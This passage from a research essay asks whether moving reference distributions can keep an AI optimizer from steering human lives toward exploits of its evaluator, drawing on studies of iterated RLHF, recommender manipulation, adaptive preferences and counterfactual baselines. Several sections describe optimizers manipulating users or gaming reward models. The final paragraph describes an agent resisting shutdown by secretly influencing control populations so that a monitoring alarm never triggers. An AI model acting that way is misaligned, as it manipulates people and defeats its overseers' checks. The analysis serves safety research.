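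Training over conversations of up to ten steps didn't produce significantly more harmful behavior than training over one or two steps. This is slight evidence against the idea that planning increases harmful behavior, but training over the longer conversations was unstable, and the researchers suspect that their method didn't optimize well enough over so many steps.

### Feedback between models and beliefs

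In those simulations, each conversation starts with a newly described user, so the population never changes. In the lock-in hypothesis of Qiu and colleagues, it does. Their proof that a group can settle on a false belief has one AI system and $N-1$ people who estimate some unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight $\lambda_2$. If

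$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1,$$

everyone ends up confident in a false answer. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. This happens because people treat the AI's belief as independent evidence when it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs, so the same evidence counts again and again.

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a small language model to see whether beliefs expressed in words would behave in the same way. The simulated people held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an authority that had learned its views from them. On every topic, their opinions lost most of their diversity and converged near one end of the range. The simulated people all ran on the same model, which may make them agree more readily than real people would.

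The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed 837,989 conversations from 167,062 people who used a free ChatGPT site over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' own messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, all six measures pointed to a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

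A new chatbot version differs from the old one in many ways besides being trained on more recent human text, so the drops in variety might have nothing to do with feedback. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask for randomized trials. Less variety in what people write to a chatbot also doesn't show that their lives are worse.

In the toy simulations in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023), an AI system drastically changed people's goals even though its influence on their values was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. This suggests that small measured effects aren't necessarily safe, but the simulations contain no data on how real people respond.

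### The part that remains untested

AI systems' influence on people is well established, mostly as small effects over days or weeks. The evidence does not establish the full loop, in which an optimizer shifts people, the anchor is updated to match them, and the optimizer reaches an exploit. A study of this loop would need a system that learns to raise a score by changing how people live, an anchor re-estimated from those same people over many rounds, and a separate measure of wellbeing to show whether their lives got worse as the score rose.

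None of the studies here combines these parts. The closest match for the optimizer is the work of Williams and colleagues, whose model learned over repeated rounds to influence simulated users for a higher score. Qiu and colleagues come closest on the anchor, with a model that keeps relearning from the people it has influenced, but it has no wellbeing score to raise. The 28-day trial followed real people and measured loneliness, but it didn't train the chatbot on the results.

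Part of the loop may already be running in commercial products. Williams and colleagues note that recommender systems are usually deployed and retrained repeatedly, so they learn from people whom earlier versions have influenced. A platform could measure the long-run effect by keeping a random group of users on a feed that doesn't learn from them, but it would have to continue for years and ask both groups how their lives were going.

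## Whether the evaluator can be corrected as lives change

Small steps give the designers time to correct the evaluator. An evaluator is most accurate near the lives it learned from, and a small step keeps people near those lives. After each step, the designers can ask people how they are doing and retrain the evaluator on the answers before letting the optimizer continue. This is the best reply to the argument against moving anchors. If it works, premise 6 is false, because the designers correct the evaluator before people have settled into the exploit.

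### Retraining in the worked example

In the worked example with the normal distribution, the evaluator scored every life with the same straight line for 50 rounds. Suppose instead that the designers survey true wellbeing every year and fit a new line to the results. When the population's mean is $m$, the new line has a slope of $1 - m/5$, and the optimizer's next step shrinks in proportion:

$$m' = m + \frac{1}{5}\left(1 - \frac{m}{5}\right).$$

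The population now slows as it approaches 5, where wellbeing is highest, and never passes it. After 50 rounds the average wellbeing is about 2.4, compared with −0.1 when nobody corrects the evaluator and about 0.1 under a fixed anchor.

The designers don't need to retrain often. If they fit a new line every 25 years, the population reaches 5 in year 25 and stays there. If they wait 50 years between fits, the method fails and the population swings between 0 and 10 forever.

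They don't need huge surveys either. Detecting the first fall in wellbeing by comparing one year's average with the next takes about a million people per survey, but comparing people within a single year is far easier. When the mean is 6, people who get one standard deviation more entertainment are about 0.2 points worse off, and a survey of about 200 people would probably reveal this. That assumes heavier users don't differ in other ways that matter, which a randomized trial could check. Companies can also act fast once they notice a fault. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update three days after finishing the rollout.

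The reply depends on whether the new judgments still track true wellbeing after people's lives have changed, so speed and cost are not the main obstacles.

### Adapting without new judgments

The easiest way to keep an evaluator current is to let it label the new data itself. Machine learning researchers study this problem as *gradual domain adaptation*, in which a classifier learns from labeled examples of one population and then has to stay accurate as that population changes, without being given more labels. In *gradual self-training*, the classifier labels the next batch of examples, the designers train a new classifier on those labels, and the new classifier labels the batch after that. If the population changes only a little between batches, most of the labels should be right.

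Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested this by training a classifier to sort American yearbook portraits into male and female. After training on photos from 1905 to 1935, it was right 98 percent of the time on other photos from those years, but only 75 percent of the time on photos from around 1970. Self-training directly on the late photos raised accuracy on them to 77 percent, while working through the years in between instead raised it to 84 percent. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, the gradual method scored 88 percent and the direct one 33 percent.

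They also proved a bound on the error. Its main assumptions are:

- At every stage, some simple classifier separates the two classes well, with a gap of $1/R$ between most examples and the boundary.
- No example moves as far as that gap in a single step.
- The share of examples in each class stays the same.

Let $L_t$ be the classifier's loss after step $t$, $\rho$ the furthest any example moves in a step, $\alpha^*$ the loss of the best available classifier, and $n$ the number of new examples. Then, with high probability,

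$$L_{t+1} \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_t + \alpha^* + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

If examples move half the gap at each step, the bound allows the loss to grow fourfold per step, so a loss of one in a million could reach its maximum in ten steps. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the loss does grow exponentially, even with unlimited data. But they also found that if each class is a round Gaussian cloud that moves slowly enough, a version of the method with unlimited data stays as accurate as any classifier could be.

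Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a much milder bound under looser assumptions. After $T$ steps with an average transport distance of $\Delta$ each, the error is at most

$$\varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the error at the start. Errors now add up instead of multiplying. Each extra step brings more data but also more labeling mistakes, so there is an ideal number of steps, and in experiments on four datasets the error first fell and then rose as $T$ grew.

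The term $T\Delta$ is the length of the path from the first population to the last. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023), a later treatment of the theory, therefore recommends intermediate stages close to the shortest path. Limiting each step of a moving anchor bounds $\Delta$ but not $T\Delta$, so the guarantee becomes vacuous after enough updates.

The measure of distance also matters. Kumar and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with a different kind of gradual change, in which each stage replaced a few more upright digits with fully rotated ones. The population shifted slowly, but each digit that changed jumped by about 55 degrees. Gradual self-training then scored 33.5 percent, about the same as skipping the intermediate stages. A KL limit permits this kind of change, as in the example of heavy sedation. Self-training needs something closer to a cap on how far each life moves.

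### When the optimizer is drawn to the errors

Hairstyles and clothes in yearbooks changed for reasons unrelated to the classifier. But an optimizer moves people toward the lives that score highest, including those the evaluator overrates, so the lives that the evaluator mislabels become more common with every step. If people move from good lives to bad ones, the share of good lives also falls, and a theorem that assumes this share is constant no longer applies.

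In the worked example, if the evaluator labels new lives with its own straight line and a new line is fitted to those labels, the fit is perfect and the line never changes, however far people have moved. Kumar and colleagues show more generally that without regularization, meaning constraints that keep a classifier simple, training a classifier on its own labels gives no pressure for it to change. Training an evaluator only on its own labels therefore can't be expected to reveal an exploit, so someone has to find out how people are actually doing.

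### Four rounds of new judgments

Experiments on language models can test what new judgments fix. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of training from feedback. In each round, a small language model wrote pairs of answers, and a much larger reward model, standing in for human judges, chose between them. The researchers trained a separate reward model on those choices, then trained the language model against that separate model.

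Retraining helped a great deal. In the first round, the judge's scores turned negative once the language model had moved more than about 200 nats from its original version. By the fourth round, the methods that restarted from the original model kept the scores positive at such distances. The reward models did best when trained on the choices from all rounds so far, not just the latest. But for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and every design tested still showed a little over-optimization after the fourth.

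The model that each round started from mattered as much as the data. Discarding the trained language model each time and starting again from the original was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest model instead, it over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the previous round's first and last models gave steady improvement on average, but couldn't fix the runs that had gone most wrong.

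This is discouraging for an anchor on human lives. Designers can restore a language model from a saved file, but they can't return a population to how it lived ten years ago. Each year of people's lives starts where the last one ended, as in the option that failed. The comparison may be too harsh, because the failing model had lost much of the variety in its answers, and a human population might keep more of its variety.

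The judge in this study also applied the same standards in every round, and nothing the language model wrote could alter them.

### Judges whose standards have moved

People who judge their own lives don't have that protection, because the optimizer changes them too. Philosophers and economists discuss a related problem, *adaptive preferences*, in which people's preferences adjust to fit the options they have. Jon Elster's example, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), is the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distrusted such preferences because they form without the person noticing, and he contrasted them with the preferences of someone who deliberately learns to want less.

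The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. People who have been deprived all their lives may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure of satisfaction makes them look better off than they are. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which about half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows complained of poor or indifferent health. He took this as a sign that the women had learned not to complain rather than that they were healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum concluded that satisfaction can't be the standard. She proposed a list of capabilities, such as bodily health and ties to other people, that everyone should have the chance to exercise.

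Donald Bruckner's reply, *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes these from sour grapes. Much of what people want fits what they can get, and this is often sensible. Someone who gives up on a career in professional sport and comes to love teaching hasn't made a mistake.

That standard protects people from officials who think they know better, but it relies on people's judgment, which the optimizer may have altered. Suppose that human company becomes harder to find as more people turn to AI companions. Someone who then says they don't miss it may, like the fox, have stopped wanting what they can't easily get, or may have discovered that they like solitude. Elster's work suggests testing this by restoring the option and seeing whether the preference reverses. In the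 experiment by Shi and colleagues, five minutes with another person lowered people's preference for a chatbot. The test would take much longer if people had lost the friendships and habits that make company enjoyable.

The worked example shows roughly how much adaptation would defeat retraining. In it, people who judge accurately place the best life at 5. Suppose that when the population's mean has moved to $m$, their standards have shifted by a fraction $a$ of that movement, so they now place the best life at $5 + am$. If the designers retrain the evaluator on these judgments every year, the mean stops drifting at $5/(1-a)$.

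| Share of the movement that standards follow | Mean after 50 rounds | Mean at which drift stops | Average wellbeing there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.4 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 6.25 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 10 | −0.1 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 25 | −37.6 |
| 1 | 10 | never | none |

If standards follow a fifth of the movement, people lose very little. If they follow half of it, people end up no better off than at the start. If they follow all of it, yearly retraining has no effect. It is unclear where real people would fall in this table, and this probably differs between, say, chronic pain and taste in entertainment.

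Judges may also repeat what an AI system has told them. If someone asks an AI assistant whether their life is going well and then fills in the survey, their answer is not independent evidence. This kind of double counting produces the lock-in result of Qiu and colleagues. Keeping track of where reports come from can reduce it. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes simulations in which each round added one AI-derived report and up to three human repetitions of it, with no new evidence. Models trained to be less sensitive to these inherited reports drifted less and made smaller errors, with average reductions of 65 to 91 percent. Tracking sources helps with secondhand claims whose source is on record, but changes in taste have no recorded source.

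### Earlier selves, later selves and outsiders

Education and cults can both change what a person wants, and the person may be grateful for either. To distinguish growth from capture, designers have to decide whose judgment of the change counts.

Earlier selves are attractive judges because the optimizer hasn't influenced them yet, but they haven't lived the life they are judging. A man who thinks at twenty that therapy is for weaklings would veto the therapy he is glad of at forty. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are transformative, in that they teach people things they couldn't have known beforehand and change what they care about. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites this as a reason against holding people to their current values.

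Later selves know what the life is like, but they will also approve of any manipulation that worked. Someone deep in an abusive cult may sincerely believe that joining was the best decision they ever made.

Outsiders have neither of these problems, as long as they are outside the optimizer's influence. But they can misjudge lives unlike their own. Healthy people tend to rate life with a serious disability lower than disabled people do, so a panel of outsiders might vote to prevent lives that are going well. The gap could also come from disabled people adapting to their condition, and it isn't obvious how to prove which group is right.

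Designers could require all three to agree, but that would block most change. The strictest objective that Carroll and colleagues examined has the same defect. Richard Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to the values of past, present and future selves. In the last row of the table, where people's standards follow them completely, the drift stops at 10 if the evaluator gives half the weight to the original population's standards, and at 6.25 if it gives them four fifths. In this example, however, the original population is right about the best life only by assumption. Real people at the start of such a process would be guessing about lives nobody had lived, as the evaluator is.

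### Trust built up in stages

In the appendices of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider how people could rely on judgments that nobody can make yet. They want AI systems to answer only *narrow* questions, which people already understand and which have clear answers. These include whether someone has eaten or whether the person on camera is real, but not whether a distant future is good.

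One proposal is to judge long-term consequences through a chain of delegation. A person today judges only what happens to them over the next 24 hours, and uses that to choose who should make the next judgment, usually the person they expect to be tomorrow. That person chooses the next delegate in the same way, and after many rounds the chain may reach people who understand enough to judge long-term consequences. The AI system would act on its prediction of their verdict. It wouldn't need to predict the verdict in detail, because for now it could keep people safe and leave their options open.

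This is much like a moving anchor with an approval test, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger, that small errors at each step could lead the process badly astray. They accept the risk because people already face it in ordinary life, where their choices today always affect who they become tomorrow. I see no flaw in that comparison when errors are random, but an optimizer that gains from errors in one direction makes them accumulate.

 

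They suggest two protections. The first is that the person who evaluates a future should not be one of the people living in it, so that an AI system gains nothing by making those people easy to please. The second is to average evaluations over many futures that looked equally good beforehand, which guards against manipulation too subtle to notice. Suppose a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advertisement that leads someone, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. In nearly all the other futures, the same person saw a different advertisement and thinks a life of paperclips would be a bad outcome. The manipulated self therefore has little effect on the average, even if nobody knows how the advertisement worked.

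Averaging over possible future selves should help against planned steering that depends on rare, carefully chosen actions. It helps less against hill climbing, which may lead to similar lives in most futures. For example, if every plausible version of a companion service draws people in, the average future self will approve of companion living.

Christiano and colleagues describe a related failure, in which most possible atmospheres would drive people mad too gradually for an observer to notice. Averaging over atmospheres would then favor madness. They tentatively suggest keeping people, where possible, in the conditions to which humans are adapted, and changing those conditions slowly. This is close to a fixed anchor, but it applies to people's surroundings rather than to how they live. They offer the whole scheme as a best guess that needs much more work.

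### Models that follow moral change

Other researchers have tried to build AI systems that keep up with changing values. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained language models on 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century, with two models for each century to stand in for people of that time. They summarized each model's values in 19 numbers, based on its answers to questions about moral choices and worldviews. They then set three tasks: to follow values as they change, to predict later values, and to interact with simulated people without holding back their moral progress.

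The researchers compared methods that update on each century's preferences with methods that extrapolate the trend. Neither kind consistently did better, and the simplest form of extrapolation never came first. On the third task, the best updating method scored 38.6 and the best extrapolating method scored 39.0. They call these results exploratory, and they found that their historical models reflected real trends in values only to a limited extent.

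The second and third tasks measure progress by closeness to the values of later centuries. This treats later values as better by definition, which is a convenient shortcut for a period that includes the abolition of slavery. If designers scored a steered population in the same way, capture would count as progress. The third task partly avoids this by comparing the simulated people with real history, in which the AI system played no part, but no such record exists for the future.

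Tomašev and colleagues study the problem with equations. In their model, the values that would serve people best change at speed $v$, and people learn about the change from experience at rate $w$. Each person has an AI assistant that updates its picture of their values at rate $\lambda$ and pulls them toward that picture with strength $\alpha$. In the long run, people's values lag behind the best ones by

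$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v.$$

With the default settings of their simulations ($\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$), the lag is $40v$, twice what it would be without the assistant. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5, so that the assistant's picture updates faster, cuts the lag to $24v$. Faster updates help because the danger in this model is that people stay stuck in the past. But the assistant has no score to raise, so the result doesn't show that faster updates would help against steering.

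In the model, people also might not ask for a correction, because they rely on the assistant as long as it matches their present values, even if those values no longer serve them well. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*, and a flattering assistant makes it worse by hiding any remaining mismatch.

Their remedy is an assistant that reduces its influence and learns faster when a person's values are far from the best ones. In a simulation, the researchers know that distance because they chose the best values themselves. Designers of a real evaluator would have to estimate it from people's judgments, including the judgments of people whose standards had already shifted.

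## Designs that let the anchor move but limit steering

Correcting the evaluator depends on human judgments, which the optimizer may have shifted. Designers could instead restrict how the anchor moves, so that it tracks changes in people except those that lead toward an exploit.

### Adding a total limit

The simplest design keeps the step limit and adds a total limit. A step may go ahead only if

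$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_t) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_0) \le T.$$

This makes premise 3 false, because it caps the distance from the start. In the normal-distribution example, a population with mean $m$ is $m^2/2$ nats from the start, so a total limit of $T$ stops the mean at $\sqrt{2T}$. The last column of the table instead applies the same limits to the exploit that one person in a million already lives.

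| Total limit (nats) | Mean stops at | Rounds to get there | Mean wellbeing | Share who could end up living the one-in-a-million exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1.5 | 18% |
| 12.5 | 5 | 25 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 20 | 6.3 | 32 | 2.2 | 100% |
| 50 | 10 | 50 | −0.1 | 100% |

In the worked example, the designers have a lot of room for error, because any limit between 4.5 and 24.5 nats gives an average wellbeing of at least 2. But 12.5 nats is the best choice only because wellbeing peaks at 5. If it peaked at 2.5 and returned to zero at 5, the same limit would leave people no better off than when they started. The designers therefore have to know roughly where the evaluator fails to choose a good limit, and if they knew that, they could probably fix the evaluator.

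Based on the last column, keeping the rare exploit below 1 percent of the population would require a total limit of about 0.08 nats. That limit would also stop the mean in the worked example at 0.4, so no single limit suits both kinds of error.

A total limit also counts changes that have nothing to do with the optimizer. If people's lives shift by three standard deviations in some unrelated, harmless way, that uses up 4.5 of the 12.5 nats, and the mean in the worked example can then reach only 4. Enough ordinary change uses up the whole limit, and the optimizer then has to stop or start holding people back, as under a fixed anchor. Designers could renew the limit once a generation, but it would then work as a large step limit instead of a total limit.

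Engineers who train language models also have to choose whether to move the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends resetting it when the penalty stalls training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, describes what can happen when the penalty is too weak. The reward rises steadily, so the run looks successful, but the model keeps moving away from the original and its results on a separate test fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. The guide first suggests strengthening the penalty and refreshing the reference. It then warns that refreshing weakens the tie to the original model's abilities, and says it is better to keep the original reference and either strengthen the penalty or stop sooner.

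The engineers in that account can see the drift because they measure distance from a frozen copy. Designers of a moving anchor could do the same even if they never enforce a total limit. Keeping the first anchor on file and publishing the distance from it every year would take very little work.

### Speed and position in a video generator

Zheng, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation*, propose a way to get the benefits of a total limit without a fixed starting point. They agree that a limit on each step controls only a model's speed and not how far it drifts. Their remedy is a second penalty, meant to control position:

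$$\beta_{\text{pos}}\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta_{\text{vel}}\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{k-1}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the current model, $\pi_{k-1}$ is the model one step earlier, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy that the trainers replace with the current model every $N$ steps. They claim that the first term prevents long-term drift by keeping the model near a recent valid version of itself.

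That claim doesn't follow from the design, because each refresh resets the position term to zero. The tilts therefore accumulate, as Ackermann and colleagues showed for any refreshed reference. If the designers in the worked example combine the step limit of 0.02 nats with a position limit of 0.5 nats, and refresh the position reference every ten rounds, the mean can move one unit every ten rounds. It reaches 10 in round 95 instead of round 50, and keeps moving.

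The experiments don't support the claim, though they do show that the method can train a good video generator. Zheng and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo 1.5 on a learned reward that combined visual quality, motion quality, and agreement with the prompt. When the three had equal weight, the two moving penalties together gave an overall reward of 0.22, the same as a fixed reference, while training with no penalty reached 0.49. When they halved the weight on visual and motion quality, the moving penalties reached 0.81, against 0.29 for the fixed reference and −0.12 for no penalty.

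These figures come from the same reward model that trained the generator, so high figures could reflect exploitation. Two other automatic measures rose slightly in the second setting, which is some evidence against that. In a study with 29 people and 32 prompts, viewers also preferred the new method to three rival methods in 68 to 86 percent of comparisons. But the viewers didn't compare it with the fixed-reference version, and the videos came from iteration 100, which is early for a test of long-term drift. The researchers don't report how far the model had moved from the original.

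The method adjusts the strength of its penalty automatically, but in the opposite direction from a safeguard, which would make drift worse. After the first 100 steps, the training program loosens the penalty by multiplying it by 0.9 if the recent average divergence is more than 50 percent above its target, and tightens it if the divergence is less than half the target.

### An anchor built from lives without the optimizer

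Designers could also let the anchor move, but only as far as people would have moved without the optimizer. This makes premise 1 false, because the anchor no longer includes people's present lives regardless of what led to them. In the worked example, if people wouldn't have changed on their own, the anchor stays fixed and the mean stops at 0.2. If they would have moved by 0.05 a round on their own, the mean stays 0.2 ahead of that trend and reaches 2.7 after 50 rounds.

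In a 2022 paper on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues tried to build such a reference for users' preferences. Their ideal reference was how a person's preferences would develop with access to all content and unlimited ability to process it. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers instead used a recommender that picks items at random, and called the resulting changes "natural" preference shifts.

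The designers first train a neural network on records of past recommendations and choices to predict how people's preferences respond to what they see, including under a recommender nobody has deployed. They then train a new recommender on the sum of three scores, which rate its choices by users' present preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would naturally have had.

The researchers tested this on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. An ordinary recommender trained for long-run engagement scored 7.49 by present preferences but −1.09 by natural ones, so it had moved users to like things they would otherwise have disliked. The penalized recommender scored 5.28 by present preferences and 4.57 by natural ones. Its engagement was about 30 percent lower, but its recommendations stayed much closer to what users would have wanted.

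In practice, designers would have to rely on the learned forecast. It ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the manipulative one's score by natural preferences, giving 2.05 when the true value was −1.09. A limit based on that estimate would have been too loose for the recommender that most needed limiting. The simulated histories were also only ten steps long, and the researchers had set up the environment so that manipulation would be rewarded.

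Judging an assistant by the preferences people would naturally have had can still reward it for influencing them. Carroll and colleagues later illustrated this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would never pursue it without encouragement, and he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his natural preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. An anchor on how people live would restrain this assistant, since he wouldn't become a poet without its influence, but it would restrain an assistant that talked him into a career he came to love just as much.

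### Ignoring one route to a higher score

A related proposal leaves the anchor alone and changes what the optimizer gets credit for. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from what they call *delicate* state, a part of the world for which it is hard to specify a reward and which is easy to manipulate on purpose. People's political beliefs are an example. An ordinary agent picks the action with the best total effect on its reward. A path-specific agent picks the action $a$ that maximizes

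$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\right],$$

where $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate state would develop under some default action $\bar a$. The agent gets no credit for anything it gains by changing that state.

In the first test, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. It adapts to changes it didn't try to cause, which is what the designers of a moving anchor want.

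The second test was the simulated news recommender in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate and estimated the default in three ways: by simulating a random recommender, by applying a simple rule for how interests usually change, and by holding interests at their starting values. All three reduced the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a random recommender caused some drift.

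Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive is enough only if the state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many sides, but they consider stability hard to prove.

The designers could treat a moving anchor as delicate. This would block planned steering, one of the causes in premise 5, much as MONA does. In the worked example, an optimizer that planned ten rounds ahead would no longer rush to a mean of 11, because it would calculate as if the present anchor were fixed. It would move people by 0.2 a round, like the hill climber. But the designers would still update the anchor after each round, so people would still reach 10 after fifty rounds.

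Treating people's whole lives as delicate would leave the optimizer with no incentive to act. So someone has to decide which changes it may pursue, perhaps better health but not different tastes. Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision.

### Why the counterfactual gets worse with time

Both proposals require estimating what would have happened under conditions that didn't occur. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single step. Suppose the optimizer opens a sports club that affects people's health both directly and by changing their tastes. To isolate the direct effect, researchers would have to observe people who joined the club but whose tastes developed as if they hadn't, which is possible only in a simulation.

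Errors in the estimate also grow over time. If the forecast of how people would have changed without the optimizer is off by 0.05 standard deviations a year, it is off by 2.5 after fifty years. An error in the direction of the exploit lets the optimizer move that much further toward it. The data also get worse, because once the optimizer reaches nearly everyone, the only records of life without it are old ones.

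Chaotic environments pose a further difficulty, according to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021). Small disturbances have large effects in these environments, so whatever an agent does, the world soon differs fundamentally from the one in which it did nothing. A strong penalty on that difference stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak penalty lets it act but no longer separates harmful effects, such as a hurricane, from harmless ones, such as an ordinary change in the weather.

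Describing the world in less detail helps somewhat, and a distribution of lives is already a coarse description. The anchor doesn't depend on which particular person missed a train. But an invention or a close election could make two histories differ in ways that show up in any description.

Even a perfect estimate would become less relevant over time. After fifty years, much of the population would have been born after the optimizer started. The comparison world would contain different people, with different schools and medicines, and it isn't clear why their lives should set the limit for anyone alive. Designers could restart the comparison every ten years to keep it relevant, but each restart would make the optimizer's effects so far part of the new baseline. In the worked example, the mean would then rise by 0.2 per decade and take about 490 years to reach 10. This drift is slow enough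 for the design to be useful, but the design would slow good changes just as much.

### Communities left alone

Designers could observe life without the optimizer instead of forecasting it, by keeping the optimizer out of some randomly chosen towns and estimating the anchor only from their residents. This also makes premise 1 false and needs no model of how preferences work. If average lives vary between towns with a standard deviation of 0.3, twenty towns with the optimizer and twenty without it would be enough to detect a shift of about 0.3. The optimizer in the worked example would cause a shift that large within two rounds.

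The main gap is that people in the comparison towns have friends and relatives elsewhere, and watch the same films. Suppose their average follows a fraction $c$ of the movement in the rest of the country. The optimizer keeps everyone else 0.2 ahead of the anchor, so $m = cm + 0.2$, and the drift stops at

$$m = \frac{0.2}{1-c}.$$

That is 0.4 if the comparison towns follow half the movement, 2 if they follow 90 percent, and 10 if they follow 98 percent. A leaky comparison still stops the drift, but much later if the towns follow nearly all of the movement. An optimizer that plans ahead would also gain by making the towns follow the movement more closely.

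Context swapping, which rotates learners between copies of an environment, is no substitute for keeping some copies free of optimizers. When Farquhar and colleagues retested it in the news simulation, it slowed the drift at first. But it also made the recommenders more accurate, and they ended up causing more drift than they did without swapping. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the method's poor results over many steps partly to the copies diverging once the process begins.

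Comparison towns can show how far the optimizer has moved people, but designers could easily misread them as evidence about harm. In the worked example, people under the optimizer are better off than people in the comparison towns in every round before the fiftieth. Their advantage begins to shrink after round 25, which is the sign of trouble, so designers would need to track the gap over time and not just check who is ahead.

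The drawback is that people in those towns go without whatever good the optimizer does. If it runs a health service, some of them will die of conditions it could have treated. A fair version would let people leave, but those who stayed would no longer be typical.

### Counting only the changes people began

A less drastic rule would update the anchor only for changes that people began themselves. The anchor would move to include a new sport that caught on without the optimizer's help, but companion living would still count as a departure if it spread because the optimizer promoted it. This rule would also make Premise 1 false, without burdening any particular town.

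The rule fails if it considers only where a change started. One percent of people in the toy population chose companion living on their own, so the change would still count as started by people if an optimizer spread it to everyone else. Designers would have to estimate how far the change would have spread without the optimizer, which again requires a forecast or comparison towns.

Asking people whether a change was their own idea can't establish whether it was. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a system turns into a conspiracy theorist. They point out that relearning his preferences later might not undo the change, because he may ask to stay as he is. Similarly, people who took up companion living under the optimizer's influence might sincerely describe it as their choice.

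Even if the designers trace every change correctly, a cure that the optimizer discovered would never enter the anchor, and the survivors' lives would always count as a departure from it. Designers could admit such changes by a separate decision, such as a vote after an independent study, but this would bring back the weaknesses of the approval test.

### Pausing and going back

Other designs accept that the anchor may move too far and try to detect this in time. Success would make premise 6 false. Kloft and Laskov's rule for software, which stops updates when too many ordinary entries fail the test, applies directly here. If people the optimizer has never influenced begin to look abnormal, the anchor has probably moved away from ordinary life.

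Suppose a life counts as abnormal if it is more than three standard deviations from the anchor's mean, and the designers pause once more than 5 percent of uninfluenced people fail this test. In the worked example, the alarm goes off in round 7, when average wellbeing is 1.1 and still rising. With a threshold of 50 percent, it would go off in round 15, when average wellbeing is 2. Both rounds come well before any harm, but the alarm responds to distance from the anchor's mean, so it would interrupt a good change just as early. If the designers then investigated, found people better off and accepted the new lives as normal, they would also reset the alarm. If the uninfluenced people had followed everyone else, the alarm would never have gone off.

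A pause also needs a safe fallback. In a discussion under *Recursive Quantilizers II*, a forum post about repeated quantilization, one commenter suggests that an AI system should return to a safe baseline policy whenever its situation isn't on a list of acceptable ones, and that people could lengthen the list over time, giving the system more freedom as experience accumulates. But switching off a health service isn't safe, and Lindner and colleagues consider it an open problem to design safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control. Experts could write a fallback by hand, such as continuing all current treatments and starting no new programs, though this takes time and isn't always possible.

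Restoring an earlier anchor is riskier than pausing. If the original anchor were restored in the worked example, the optimizer would raise its penalized score by pulling people back toward a mean of 0.2, even from 5, where they are best off. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing old changes can do severe harm, since other people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. The designers should therefore stop the optimizer before they restore the anchor, and let people decide how much of the change in their lives to reverse.

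Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent which earns reward for as long as it runs has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. If the agent plans ahead, the easiest way to do that here would be to influence the supposedly uninfluenced people a little, so that they never looked abnormal.

### Conditions for another round of quantilization

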